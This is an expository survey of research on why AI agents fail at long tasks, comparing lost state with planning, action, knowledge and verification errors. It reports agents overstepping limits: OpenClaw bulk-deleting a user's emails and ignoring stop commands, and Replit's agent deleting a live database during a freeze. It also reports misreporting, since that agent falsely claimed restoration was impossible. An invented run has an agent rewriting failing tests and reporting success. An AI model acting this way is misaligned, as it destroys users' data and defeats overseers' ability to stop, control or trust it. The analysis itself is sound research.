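# How much long-horizon agent failure comes from lost state, and how much from other causes

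## What lost state is, and the other ways a long task fails

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, reads the result, and chooses again, until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit set by its operator. Agents repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data. They do well on many short jobs but fail much more often on long ones, and the causes are hard to separate. An agent may lose track of something it had already established, such as which file it was editing, what the user had forbidden, or how far it had got. It may also retain all of this and still fail because it chose a bad plan, typed a wrong command, or lacked knowledge that the job required. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, blamed both kinds of weakness in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep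 sound great* (Goldman, 2026). He called long-horizon planning "still weak" and said memory in many agents is "either nonexistent or fragile". Published studies disagree widely on how much failure comes from lost information and how much from other causes. This matters to people who build agents, because improving an agent's memory does not fix its planning.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure the length of a task by the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need. Their example, finding and buying wireless headphones under $200, needs eight. By that standard, a task that needs few actions is still short even if an agent spends fifty actions stuck on one easy sub-task and fails.

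### How an agent works

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 recorded attempts by agents at real tasks. Their way of dividing an attempt into steps is a good one to adopt. Each *step* consists of a thought (the text the model writes before acting), an action, and the observation the environment returns. The whole sequence of steps is a *run*, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace. Their runs averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, and 33 on TerminalBench, where they solve tasks at a command line, and the longest reached 200.

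The model retains nothing between steps. Its only information about the run so far is the text that the surrounding software, the *harness*, gives it: the user's instructions, the earlier thoughts and actions, and the latest result. The harness also runs the actions. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its *context window*, and a long run eventually produces more history than fits. One common solution is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the older part of the run with a summary and the agent continues from there. The summary leaves things out, and when it is written nobody knows which details later steps will need. Users of one agent, OpenClaw, have complained of losing days of accumulated context this way without notice, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

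### Where state lives, and how an agent loses it

*State* means the facts at a given moment of a run that later steps need, such as the value of a variable, the files already changed, progress through a list, the user's constraints, and the goal. Some of it is in the context. Some may be in notes or instruction files outside the context, which the harness loads or the agent reopens when needed. The rest is in the environment, as database rows or code on disk.

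Context, notes and the environment have different weaknesses as places to keep state. The model can see what is in its context, but the context is finite. Notes survive compaction, but they can go out of date, and they help only when something brings them back into context. The environment always reflects its own current state, so an agent that is unsure what a file contains can open it. But the file won't show that the user said an hour earlier to leave it alone. Constraints and goals exist only in the context and in notes, so an agent that has lost them usually cannot recover them by inspecting the environment.

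*Lost state* is state that the agent was once told or had observed but later lacked, overlooked or got wrong. These are three quite different events.

The harness may have dropped the information from the context by truncating the history or leaving it out of a summary. The natural remedies are larger context windows, better summaries and written notes.

A model can fail to use information that is still in its context, and a larger context window does not help with this. Rahman and colleagues prepared a codebook of 88 failure labels before classifying any mistakes. One label, "retrieval failure", is for cases where the relevant information is present but the agent does not retrieve it. The language model that assigned the labels never used it across 6,967 mistakes. The failure may still have occurred, because such cases also fit "ignored evidence", for failing to use information gathered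 earlier, and "constraint drift", for no longer applying a rule established earlier.

The agent may instead have updated the information wrongly or confused it with something else. For example, it may mistake one version of a file for another, act as if it had run a test that it never ran, or repeat finished work because its record of progress is wrong. Wang and colleagues give a borderline example in which someone renames the columns of a database and the agent keeps writing queries against the old layout. The case fits the definition because the agent once observed the layout and now has it wrong. But the agent never saw the new layout, and Wang and colleagues classify the case as a change in the environment that the agent failed to detect.

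An agent can also fail because it makes a false assumption about something it never observed. Another database agent in Wang and colleagues' collection assumes that every table has a column called `created_at`. A third agent, asked to change file permissions, assumes that certain files belong to the user and never checks. Both are cases of missing knowledge rather than lost state, because neither agent had ever established whether its assumption was true. An agent can avoid this kind of failure by checking.

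The two can be hard to tell apart in the record of a run, because in both the agent acts on a false belief. The only way to separate them is to check whether the agent saw the true fact at an earlier step. Labelling schemes do not always require that check. Rahman and colleagues define "false assumption" as assuming an untrue fact about the code, environment or state, whether or not the agent had already seen the true one, so some lost state may well be counted under that label.

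### The rival causes

Bad planning is the most familiar cause of failure other than lost state. The agent has the facts but picks an approach that cannot reach the goal, or takes sensible actions in a harmful order. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a database agent drops the backup before it has finished transferring the data. Faulty actions are errors in carrying out a sound plan, such as using a bad flag, writing invalid syntax, or making the right edit in the wrong file. They include tool misuse, since an agent that mangles the quotation marks in a shell command has neither forgotten anything nor planned badly.

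Missing knowledge covers the unchecked assumptions above, and also inventions, such as a call to a library function that does not exist.

Misperception is a failure to take in what the environment has just returned. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that runs a command without the necessary permission, overlooks the resulting error, and issues further commands that depend on a change that never took place. The agent is then wrong about the current state, and someone who started reading its log ten steps later might call that a memory problem. Something similar seems to have happened in July 2025 to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. He says that the agent misinterpreted a single failed command and that the errors that followed destroyed his files. His account appears in a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive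 of reported harms.

The last kind of failure is poor checking, where the agent never tests its work, tests the wrong thing, or declares success despite a failed test. Poor checking is seldom the first error, but it lets errors from any other source remain until the end of the run.

These causes can occur together. Wang and colleagues designed their seven categories to overlap, so that one run can have several labels, and they give the example of a planning failure that stemmed from forgetting a constraint. Recording both causes is useful to someone repairing the agent, since explicit tracking of constraints would help in that case and more training in planning might not. A study that allows only one label per failure would have to leave out one of the two causes.

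### Two incidents and what they establish

The best-known case of apparent lost state is from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had for weeks let OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home, sort a small test inbox. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she told it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands until she reached the computer and killed the processes. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

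If she is right, this is a clear case of state dropping out of the context. But the evidence is weaker than the retellings suggest. The explanation comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her alone. TechCrunch could not verify the events independently, and its article *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have skipped her latest instruction and gone back to those for the test inbox. The Daily Star states as fact that the summary omitted her rule, but does not show the summary. Yue was less certain. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. When someone proposed these instructions as the cause, she answered "Maybe I missed something", in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

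Asked afterwards whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," an exchange Gizmodo also describes. The reply does little to show that the instruction had been in context all along, because Yue's question had just restated the rule and a language model can agree with whatever is in its prompt. If compaction dropped the earlier instruction, that still does not explain why the messages telling the agent to stop, which were minutes old at most, had no effect. The harness may not have passed them to the model while it was working, or the model may have received them and carried on; the published accounts do not establish which. The incident is a plausible example of lost state, but the evidence is one witness's account, with no log to check it against.

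The other incident is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application by chatting with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" Lemkin had declared. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

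The cause is unclear. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results and had run commands without permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent also cited a directive that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", wording that does not appear in Lemkin's question as the article quotes it. This is weak evidence that the agent still had access to the rule and had overlooked or overridden it, because a model's explanation of its actions is newly generated text, not a record of what caused them. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the freeze was in the context when the agent issued the command.

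Nothing technical enforced the freeze either, since it was only a request in a chat. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes posts in which Lemkin complained that the agent broke the freeze again about a day later, within seconds of the morning's first exchange. Masad's remedies were to separate the development database from the live one and to build a planning-only mode. Both limit what a mistaken agent can touch, so they would work whatever the cause of the mistake.

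One error fairly clearly did not come from lost state. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but the restoration then worked. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described the feature, so the agent either lacked information about its own platform or made the answer up.

### One run, three labels

Records of real incidents have gaps, so this example uses an invented run in which every step is visible. A user asks an agent to switch the dates in a shop's customer emails from American to European order, and adds that nothing in the `billing` folder may change this week because auditors are working from it. The code contains two files called `dates.py`, one in `mail` and one in `billing`. At step 2 the agent lists both and writes that it may change only the `mail` copy. It spends the next twenty steps on the email code while long test logs accumulate.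 At step 24 the agent writes "update the date helper" and edits `billing/dates.py`, even though the context has not been compacted and the user's instruction is still at the top of it.

The invoice tests fail at step 25. At step 26 the agent tries to patch the invoice code with a command that the tool rejects. At step 27 it sends the same command again. At step 28 it rewrites the invoice tests to expect the new dates, and at step 29 it reports success.

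The error at step 24 fits three labels in Rahman and colleagues' codebook equally well. The memory label "constraint drift" fits because the agent stopped applying a rule it had noted earlier. The planning label "ignored a constraint" also fits, as does the action label "wrong target", which means the right kind of operation on the wrong file. A fuller explanation from the agent might have settled the question. Planning would be the fair choice if the agent had written that the quickest fix was in `billing` whatever the user said, and action would be if it had named the `mail` copy and then typed the other path. But "Update the date helper" is consistent with all three labels, so it is not surprising that labellers disagree.

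Studies also count different things, which adds to the labeling problem. Some count every mistake, which in this run means five, at steps 24, 26, 27, 28 and 29. Some count only the *first mistake* of each run, here step 24. Others count failed runs and assign one or more causes to each. If a study allows several causes per run, the shares can add up to more than 100%.

The choice of unit depends on a distinction between a *root fault*, which is a fresh error, and a *cascade*, which follows from an earlier error. Step 24 is a root fault. The other four mistakes are cascades, since the agent would have had no invoice code to patch if it had left `billing` alone. Counting every mistake therefore gives extra weight to what agents do after they have already gone wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' data, faulty actions make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Only 35% of faulty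 actions are root faults, compared with 74% of memory mistakes, so a count of every mistake will tend to make memory mistakes look like a small problem next to the cascades they cause.

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, no single step marked the turn for the worse, so a count of first mistakes leaves those runs out. They probably include runs in which state eroded slowly over many mediocre steps. Their definition of a mistake also requires the step to be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, which can exclude clear cases of lost state. If the harness had compacted the invented run at step 15 and dropped the sentence about the auditors, the edit at step 24 would be such a case. Read strictly, though, the definition would not count that edit as a mistake, because the agent no longer had any reason to avoid the file.

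No single label captures lost state, so two counts are more useful than one. The *narrow count* is the share of failures whose label mentions memory, lost history or confused entities. The *wide count* adds labels that lost state may explain, such as repeated steps, dropped constraints and ignored evidence. These added labels are all defined in terms of something the agent had earlier done, found or been told. "Wrong target" is not, so both counts exclude it. The counts for the invented run are as follows.

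| Label given to step 24 | Narrow, every mistake | Wide, every mistake | Narrow, first mistake | Wide, first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: constraint drift | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Planning: ignored a constraint | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Action: wrong target | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Even when every step of a single run is visible, the share of lost state can come out anywhere from 0% to 100%. The wide count includes the repeated command at step 27 in every row, although the rejected attempt was only one step earlier and the agent was more likely stuck than forgetful. In cases like this, the wide count overstates lost state. The narrow count can overstate it too, because Rahman and colleagues' memory family includes "accumulated errors", meaning work built on an earlier flawed result, which an agent can do with perfect recall. Both counts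 also miss any lost state that a labeller has recorded as a wrong target or a false assumption. They give only a rough range for the true share, which can fall outside it.

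## What failed coding and terminal runs show

In the largest collection of labelled agent mistakes, Rahman and colleagues placed 86 of 6,967 mistakes (1.2%) in the family they call "memory and context". By this narrow count, lost state is a minor problem in coding work, but the count depends heavily on which runs went into the collection and what its annotators counted as a mistake. Some studies of similar tasks are consistent with much larger shares.

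### How the mistakes got their labels

Of the 2,518 runs, 1,851 come from TerminalBench, 565 from SWE-bench and 102 from BixBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics analyses. Rahman and colleagues call the TerminalBench runs "computer use", which is a little misleading because the agents type commands in a terminal rather than click through a desktop or browser. The coding and terminal runs used five models released in 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2) and four harnesses.

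Two human annotators separately looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. For the coding and terminal runs, the team also checked the step-by-step labels that came with the existing collections it drew on. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, committed the agent to something in thought or action rather than just looking at the environment, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

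The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then served as an *LLM judge*, reading each run with the human marks in place. It gave each marked step a family and a finer label, and classified it as a root fault or a cascade. The human marks alone determined which steps were wrong. The science runs have marks only for their first mistakes, so all 6,967 mistakes come from coding and terminal work.

| Family | Mistakes | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family | Share of all root faults |
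|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 3,144 | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 1,674 | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning and inference | 749 | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tool and environment | 479 | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Metacognition (judging its own progress) | 297 | 4.3% | 19% | 2% |
| Termination | 189 | 2.7% | 62% | 4% |
| Verification and testing | 182 | 2.6% | 43% | 2% |
| Perception | 102 | 1.5% | 51% | 2% |
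| Memory and context | 86 | 1.2% | 74% | 2% |
| Output and formatting | 65 | 0.9% | 68% | 1% |

The last column is each family's count multiplied by its root share. Memory accounts for about 64 of roughly 3,158 root faults, so excluding the cascades raises its share only from 1.2% to 2%.

First mistakes follow a similar pattern. Reasoning and planning errors come first in 46% of the runs that go wrong, and faulty actions come first in 24%. Memory and six other families of error account for the remaining 30%. A first mistake should be a root fault, since no earlier mistake could have caused it. Even if all 64 memory root faults came first in their runs, memory errors would have started only 6% of the 1,088 coding and terminal runs with at least one wrong step.

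Memory mistakes also show no sign of piling up as the history grows. Rahman and colleagues split each run into thirds and found memory mistakes rare in all three. Tool and environment mistakes, many of them missing dependencies or wrong guesses about which software was installed, fell from 14% of mistakes in the first third to about 3% in the last. Mistakes in ending the task or checking the work appeared only late in the runs.

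### Why 1.2% is probably too low

About 89% of the wrong steps come from terminal runs. This is partly because there are more of those runs, and partly because a terminal run that goes wrong has 7.5 wrong steps on average, compared with 2.8 for a coding run. One terminal run with many rejected commands can outweigh several coding runs in which the agent forgot something once. Counting root faults corrects for some of this, which is a reason to prefer the 2% figure.

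The paper's definition of a mistake leaves out some effects of lost state, and recounting the mistakes can't correct for that. An agent that has forgotten what a file contains will usually open it again. Reopening the file only inspects the environment, so it isn't a mistake under the paper's definition, however often the agent does it and however much of the context window it uses. The memory family includes a label for "redundant rework", but the judge could apply it only to steps that humans had already marked as wrong.

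The runs were also fairly short. In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues drew from the collection, the median length was 23 steps for failed coding runs and 24 for failed terminal runs. The judge never used the label "over-summarized context", which describes a summary that drops details needed later, but most of these runs probably never needed a summary. We can therefore learn little from this result about agents that work for hours and go through compaction several times.

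OpenHands, one of the harnesses, does not record the agent's thoughts. If the agent edits the wrong file, the judge sees only the edit and would naturally label it "wrong target", whatever the cause.

### How high a wide count could go

Five labels outside the memory family belong in the wide count: "ignored evidence" (reasoning), "ignored a constraint" and "drifted off task" (planning), "repeated same action" (action), and "context mismanaged" (tool and environment faults). The last covers flooding the context window or dropping history the agent still needed, so it is already close to a memory label.

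Different judge models often disagree about the finest labels, so Rahman and colleagues draw their conclusions from whole families of labels. Family totals are also a safer basis for an upper limit on repeated actions, drift and ignored constraints combined. The most common label is "flawed strategy", an approach that cannot reach the goal, so there cannot be more repeated actions than flawed strategies. Flawed strategy belongs to the planning family, and drift and ignored constraints can account for no more than the rest of that family. These three labels together therefore cannot exceed the planning family's total of 1,674 mistakes, or 24.0%.

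The wide count would be highest if every reasoning mistake were ignored evidence and every tool or environment mistake were mismanaged context. With memory mistakes added, it would reach 2,988 mistakes, or 43%. The true figure must be much lower, because the reasoning family also includes false assumptions, misdiagnosed bugs and invented functions, and the tool family includes missing software and bad quoting.

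Many mistakes that carry one of the five labels will have nothing to do with lost state either. "Ignored a constraint" includes exceeding a limit on time, budget, steps or disk space, which an agent can do even when it knows the limit. Drift can begin when an agent finds a side problem that looks easier than the one it was given. Rahman and colleagues find that repeated actions are usually cascades, like the repeated command in the invented run.

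So the wide count lies somewhere between 1.2% and 43% of mistakes, most likely in the lower half. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to work on memory. The narrow count and the limit on first mistakes are tighter, but they cover only errors that left a recognisable sign.

### Failed runs with no wrong step

About 43% of all failed runs (588) had no decisive mistake. The share was 50% for coding runs, 43% for terminal runs and 28% for science runs. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually.

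Runs without a marked step add nothing to the 6,967 labelled mistakes, so the family shares and the 43% ceiling don't cover them. Some of these agents may have taken sensible steps until they ran out of turns. Others may have kept rereading the same files because they could not retain the contents. Rahman and colleagues do not sort these runs by cause. If forgetting is common among them, lost state could account for a much larger share of failed runs than of labelled mistakes.

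The runs that do have a first mistake point to a different weakness, because agents often could not repair the damage. Coding agents still solved the task in 76% of these runs, whether or not they had noticed the mistake. Terminal agents solved 18% when they noticed it and 16% when they did not. Memory loss does not explain why an agent that knows about its mistake still can't fix it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between coding and terminal agents to feedback, since a failing test catches errors that a coding agent's own reasoning misses, while a terminal often gives no comparable signal. They treat these results as directional because the samples are smaller.

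### When the history outgrows the context window

Counting failed runs instead of wrong steps can capture some of what Rahman and colleagues leave out. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduces a benchmark of larger software changes, many spread over several files, and analyzes failures by six models. GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and picked one cause. The shares below come from the paper's counts and leave out some smaller categories.

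| Model | Failed runs | Context overflow | Stuck in a loop | Tool use | Syntax error | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 7% | 1% | 18% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 541 | 2% | 1% | 70% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 32% | 19% | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 712 | 7% | 1% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 789 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B | 643 | 1% | 10% | 42% | 23% | 12% |

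Half of Claude Sonnet 4's failures are either context overflow or loops. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for this model, 35.6% for overflow and 17.0% for "endless file reading", but these also total about half. For the other five models combined, overflow accounts for about 3% of failures and loops for about 2.5%, so averaging these rates over all six models would mostly reflect Claude Sonnet 4.

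It is also doubtful that overflow is lost state. Every run in that category ended without the agent submitting a patch, which suggests that the run stopped when the history filled the window, rather than that the agent continued with missing information. Compacting the history might have rescued some of these runs, but in others it might have dropped something important and caused a failure from lost state. The overflow figure does show that the agent had trouble keeping its history small enough to work with.

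The loops are harder to interpret. The paper describes an agent that keeps reading the same files, searching for keywords and viewing snippets without starting on the change. The paper attributes this to the agent gathering the information successfully but failing to turn it into code, though an agent that had forgotten what it read would behave the same way. If the paper's explanation is right, the weakness is in planning, and loops belong in the wide count, not the narrow one.

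The budget may also have caused some of Sonnet 4's failures. In the failure analysis, each run could cost at most $2, and Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks. It solved 42.7% in the paper's main results, which list a limit on turns but none on cost. More than a quarter of its failures in the analysis were classified as "other", a category that often covers runs that exceeded a cost or time limit. An agent that reads many files will reach a cost limit sooner than most.

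The judge saw only the last 20 turns of runs that could last 50, so it often could not have recognised forgetting anyway. Suppose an agent learned at turn 8 that a function had two callers, then updated only one of them at turn 40. The judge would see an incomplete patch and choose "wrong solution". The 20-turn window was reasonable for the study's purpose, since it agreed better with human labels than windows of 10 or 40 turns, but it makes the analysis a poor way to measure lost state.

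### Failures blamed on poor checking

Results differ again for newer models on terminal tasks. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran several models twice on every task in Terminal-Bench 2 and had GPT-5.4 choose the single cause most responsible for each failure from nine labels in three classes. Verification was the largest class for all four frontier models tested, with 47% to 60% of failures. The agents usually made a plausible attempt and then stopped without properly checking that it had worked. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to run a check that was too weak to find the problem, while GPT-5.3-Codex more often ran no check or the wrong one.

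"Context loss" is one of three labels in a class called coherence, along with derailment and a mismatch between reasoning and action. Subtracting the other two classes leaves at most 28% of Opus 4.6's failures and at most 20% of GPT-5.3-Codex's for the whole coherence class, so context loss cannot account for more than that. Repeated steps made up no more than 7% of failures for any of the frontier models. Adding them to the coherence class puts the wide count at no more than 35% for Opus 4.6 and 27% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

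These percentages are based on few runs. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, and each model attempted each task twice, for 178 attempts. Rahman and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 solves about 82% of the tasks. If it did as well here, it failed about 32 attempts, and each failure would account for about three percentage points in its breakdown.

Verification failures account for 2.6% of mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' study and around half of failures in Hua and colleagues' study. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the question each judge had to answer. Rahman and colleagues asked what was wrong with each bad step. Hua and colleagues asked for the one cause that best explained why the run failed. A careful check at the end would have caught almost any error, so the judge could nearly always answer that the agent didn't check.

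*APEX-SWE* (2026) shows the same tendency. A review of failed integration tasks, in which agents have to make several software services work together, attributes 52% of failures to insufficient verification. In one example, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script to find products that were running low and email an alert. The script passed five of seven tests but reported only three of the six products. The run was labelled as insufficient verification because the agent never compared its output with the required state. The label does not show why the script missed three products, since a forgotten filter condition, a misread table and a coding bug would all fall into the same category.

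Lost state may therefore be common even when the verification share is high. A high share means that better checking would catch many failures, but it doesn't show how the errors arose.

### Wrong solutions and missing knowledge

In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human engineers have vetted. Each model tried every task three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed. Three of the researchers compared the failed patches with the ones human developers had written, traced each failed run by hand to the earliest point that decided its failure, and gave the run one label.

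The largest group, 90 failures or 37%, had a faulty strategy or logic. In these runs the agent found the right code but wrote an incomplete or wrong fix. For instance, Claude was asked to let a library write a certain kind of table with custom header rows. It changed the code that writes the tables but not the code that reads them back, so the library crashed when it tried to read its own output.

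Another 71 failures, or 29%, came from misunderstanding the problem. In 44 of these, the agent misinterpreted the issue or lacked knowledge of the field, such as the rules for how a web server answers a request for headers only. In the other 27, it followed a misleading hint in the issue or in a code comment. A further 17 failures, or 7%, came from not finding every place that needed a change. All three models missed a PostgreSQL class that was in a different folder from the code it extended.

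Missing knowledge accounts for about a quarter of the failures if it includes the 44 misinterpretations and the 17 incomplete searches. Flawed solutions account for more than a third. None of Jiang and colleagues' examples for these groups involves an agent forgetting something it had found out. The agent that broke the table reader could have looked at the reading code but did not connect it with the change.

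The category closest to a state error is "tool failure / silent state hallucination", with four cases (1.6%). In one, GPT-5 worked out the correct fix and tried to apply it with a text-replacement command. The pattern matched nothing, so the file stayed the same, but the command still reported success. When the tests kept failing, GPT-5 concluded that its idea was wrong and dropped it for a worse one. Its false belief about the file was an unchecked assumption rather than lost state, because it had never seen evidence that the edit had failed.

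In 40 of the 243 failures (16.5%), the official tests rejected a patch that Jiang and colleagues judged plausible and semantically correct. One test required the code to handle a type of error not mentioned in the issue. Excluding these 40 cases would raise the share of failures attributed to flawed strategy and logic to 44%.

Weaker agents seem to have had more trouble finding the right file. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that agents never found it in 35% to 40% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the small Nemotron-3 30B failed to find the file in more than half of its unresolved runs, while Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly reached the right lines and then wrote a bad patch.

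The same study gives more direct evidence about lost state, because it varied how the harness managed the agent's history. With a context budget of 128,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the different methods changed the number of failed runs only slightly and hardly changed the stage at which they failed. If these agents had often been losing track of what they had found, the choice of method should have mattered more. The result applies to SWE-bench tasks at that budget, and longer tasks could well turn out differently.

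Jiang and colleagues' scheme has no label for memory, so it could not have measured the share of failures that memory caused. Other schemes also lack this label. In *ReTerm* (2026), which trains terminal agents to recover from errors, the judge files a wrong "state model" under planning and wasted context under resource management. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) groups 25 kinds of failure by phase of the work: locating the problem, repairing it, and iterating and validating. An agent can lose state in any of those phases. These schemes show where a run broke down, which is often what a developer wants to know, but the absence of memory from their results is not evidence that agents remember well.

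### When requirements arrive during the run

The tasks discussed so far require agents to remember little. A SWE-bench agent gets the whole issue at the start and can reopen the code on disk. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents in a setting closer to ordinary use, in which a simulated user brings up requirements over the course of a conversation. Agents perform worse in this setting. To find out why, the study had GPT-5.5 assign any of five labels to each of 287 failed runs.

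"Forgotten requirement" and "technical implementation bug" each made up about a third of the labels. The second covers code that is wrong even though the agent had the requirement and understood it. Misinterpretations and bad assumptions accounted for about 14%. Another 12% were for cases where the simulated user never mentioned something the tests required, so the agent was not to blame.

Forgotten requirements make up a third of the labels, far more than in any of the narrow counts from ordinary issue-fixing. The label is somewhat broad, though. It applies when a requirement came up earlier in the run and is missing from the final code, so it can include cases where the agent put the requirement off and ran out of turns, or removed it while fixing something else. Since one run can have several labels, more than a third of failed runs could have the forgotten-requirement label.

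Even with a generous discount, the difference from the 1.2% is too large for labelling alone to explain. Most of the low figures for memory come from benchmarks that state everything at the start, so agents have few requirements from conversation to lose.

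## What failed computer-use, web and tool-calling runs show

Agents that work through websites, desktop applications and business databases seem more likely to lose state than agents that repair code. For example, a price on one web page disappears from view when the agent opens the next, and a rule in a chat message may not appear anywhere else. The broadest collection of such runs shows a larger share of memory failures than most of the coding studies, but its headline figure is too high.

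Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web, operating-system, database and robot-arm tasks of increasing length, and an LLM judge sorted the failures into seven categories. Three of these describe limits in how the agent is built: memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumption. Together they make up 27.5% of failures in the paper's main chart, but about 15% according to the figures in its appendix.

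### Correcting the headline figure

The chart's caption refers to more than 3,100 failed runs, but that is the number of all runs. Of 3,132 runs, 1,137 succeeded and 1,995 failed. This slip does not explain the 27.5%, though. According to the appendix, the three design categories cover 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, and no average of those two numbers can exceed 20.8%. Weighting them by each model's failed runs gives 14.8%. (The two shares add up to 27.4%, which may be a coincidence.)

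The table gives the largest shares, with dashes for smaller categories.

| Group | Failed runs | Planning error | Environment | Instruction | Memory limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 582 | 74.9% | 11.3% | – | 6.2% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | 17.3% | 25.9% | 15.1% |
| Database | 53 | 79.3% | – | – | 0% |
| Robot arm | 78 | 94.9% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini, all tasks | 1,145 | 64.9% | – | – | 18.3% |
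| Claude 4 Sonnet, all tasks | 850 | 46.5% | 32.5% | 16.5% | 2.2% |

These percentages are approximate. Claude's categories add up to about 102%, perhaps because some runs have two labels. One caption also lists older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same run counts.

Memory limitation accounts for about 11% of all failures, and catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together account for roughly 3%. False assumptions mostly come from missing knowledge rather than lost state, so the narrow count lies between 11% and 15%. Rahman and colleagues, whose terminal runs also consist of typed commands, put 1.2% of mistakes in their memory family.

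GPT-5-mini accounts for about nine in ten of the memory-limitation failures. On operating-system tasks, the label covers a quarter of that model's failures. If Wang and colleagues had tested only Claude, they would have reported about 2%. They suggest that Claude retains its context better. That may be right, but the judge could also have been more likely to label a weaker model's muddled runs as memory failures. Either way, the pooled 11% depends heavily on which models were tested.

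### What "forgetting" means here

Wang and colleagues use "memory limitation" for information that has left the context, because the harness truncated the history, summarised it badly or retrieved only part of it. Their examples of "catastrophic forgetting" are different. In each of them the information is still in the context and the agent fails to use it. A user tells a database agent never to touch the payments schema, for instance, and during a later clean-up the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables. (In machine learning the term usually means something else, a network losing old skills as it trains on new ones.)

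The longer definition in the appendix makes this distinction less clear because it lists small context windows and poor retrieval among the causes of forgetting. But forgetting is at 3% or less, so the overlap hardly affects the totals.

A bigger problem is that forgotten constraints can end up under "instruction", the category for vague or misunderstood requests. Wang and colleagues labeled their example runs by checking first for trouble in the environment, then for an action that breaks an explicit constraint, and only later for forgetting. By that rule, the proposal to drop the payments index would be an instruction failure. It is not clear whether the judge followed the same order across all 1,995 failures. If it did, some of the instruction failures on operating-system tasks are really lost state. Those instruction failures make up about 17% of all failures, and adding them all to the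 three design categories gives a wide count of roughly a third. That is surely too high, because the instruction category also includes requests that nobody could carry out as written, such as a query for "churned users" with no definition of churn.

In two of the paper's web examples, the agent looks up the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, and never reports it. One agent writes that it will give the answer after visiting the Video Games category, then keeps returning there until it reaches the 60-step limit. The other leaves the page and starts looking for the order again, as if it had never seen the total. The first agent states a bad plan, while the second seems to have forgotten the total. Their actions are almost the same, so a judge labelling the failures could hardly tell them apart without the agents' written thoughts.

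In three of the command-line examples, the agent stops its task, such as adding up a list of integers, and counts the files in the `/etc` directory instead. The note on one of them describes reasoning that "gradually drifted away" from the task, although the change happens in a single step. The same detour in three different runs suggests a common source, perhaps an earlier version of the task or an example in the prompt, rather than three separate lapses of memory.

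### Planning errors with nothing to forget

Planning errors make up more than half of all failures in the study and nearly all failures on robot-arm tasks. We can learn little about memory from the robot-arm figure, however, because the agent had to write its whole list of actions before the arm moved, and the simulator then carried out the list. The agent didn't work in a loop or build up a history, so it had no earlier observations to lose.

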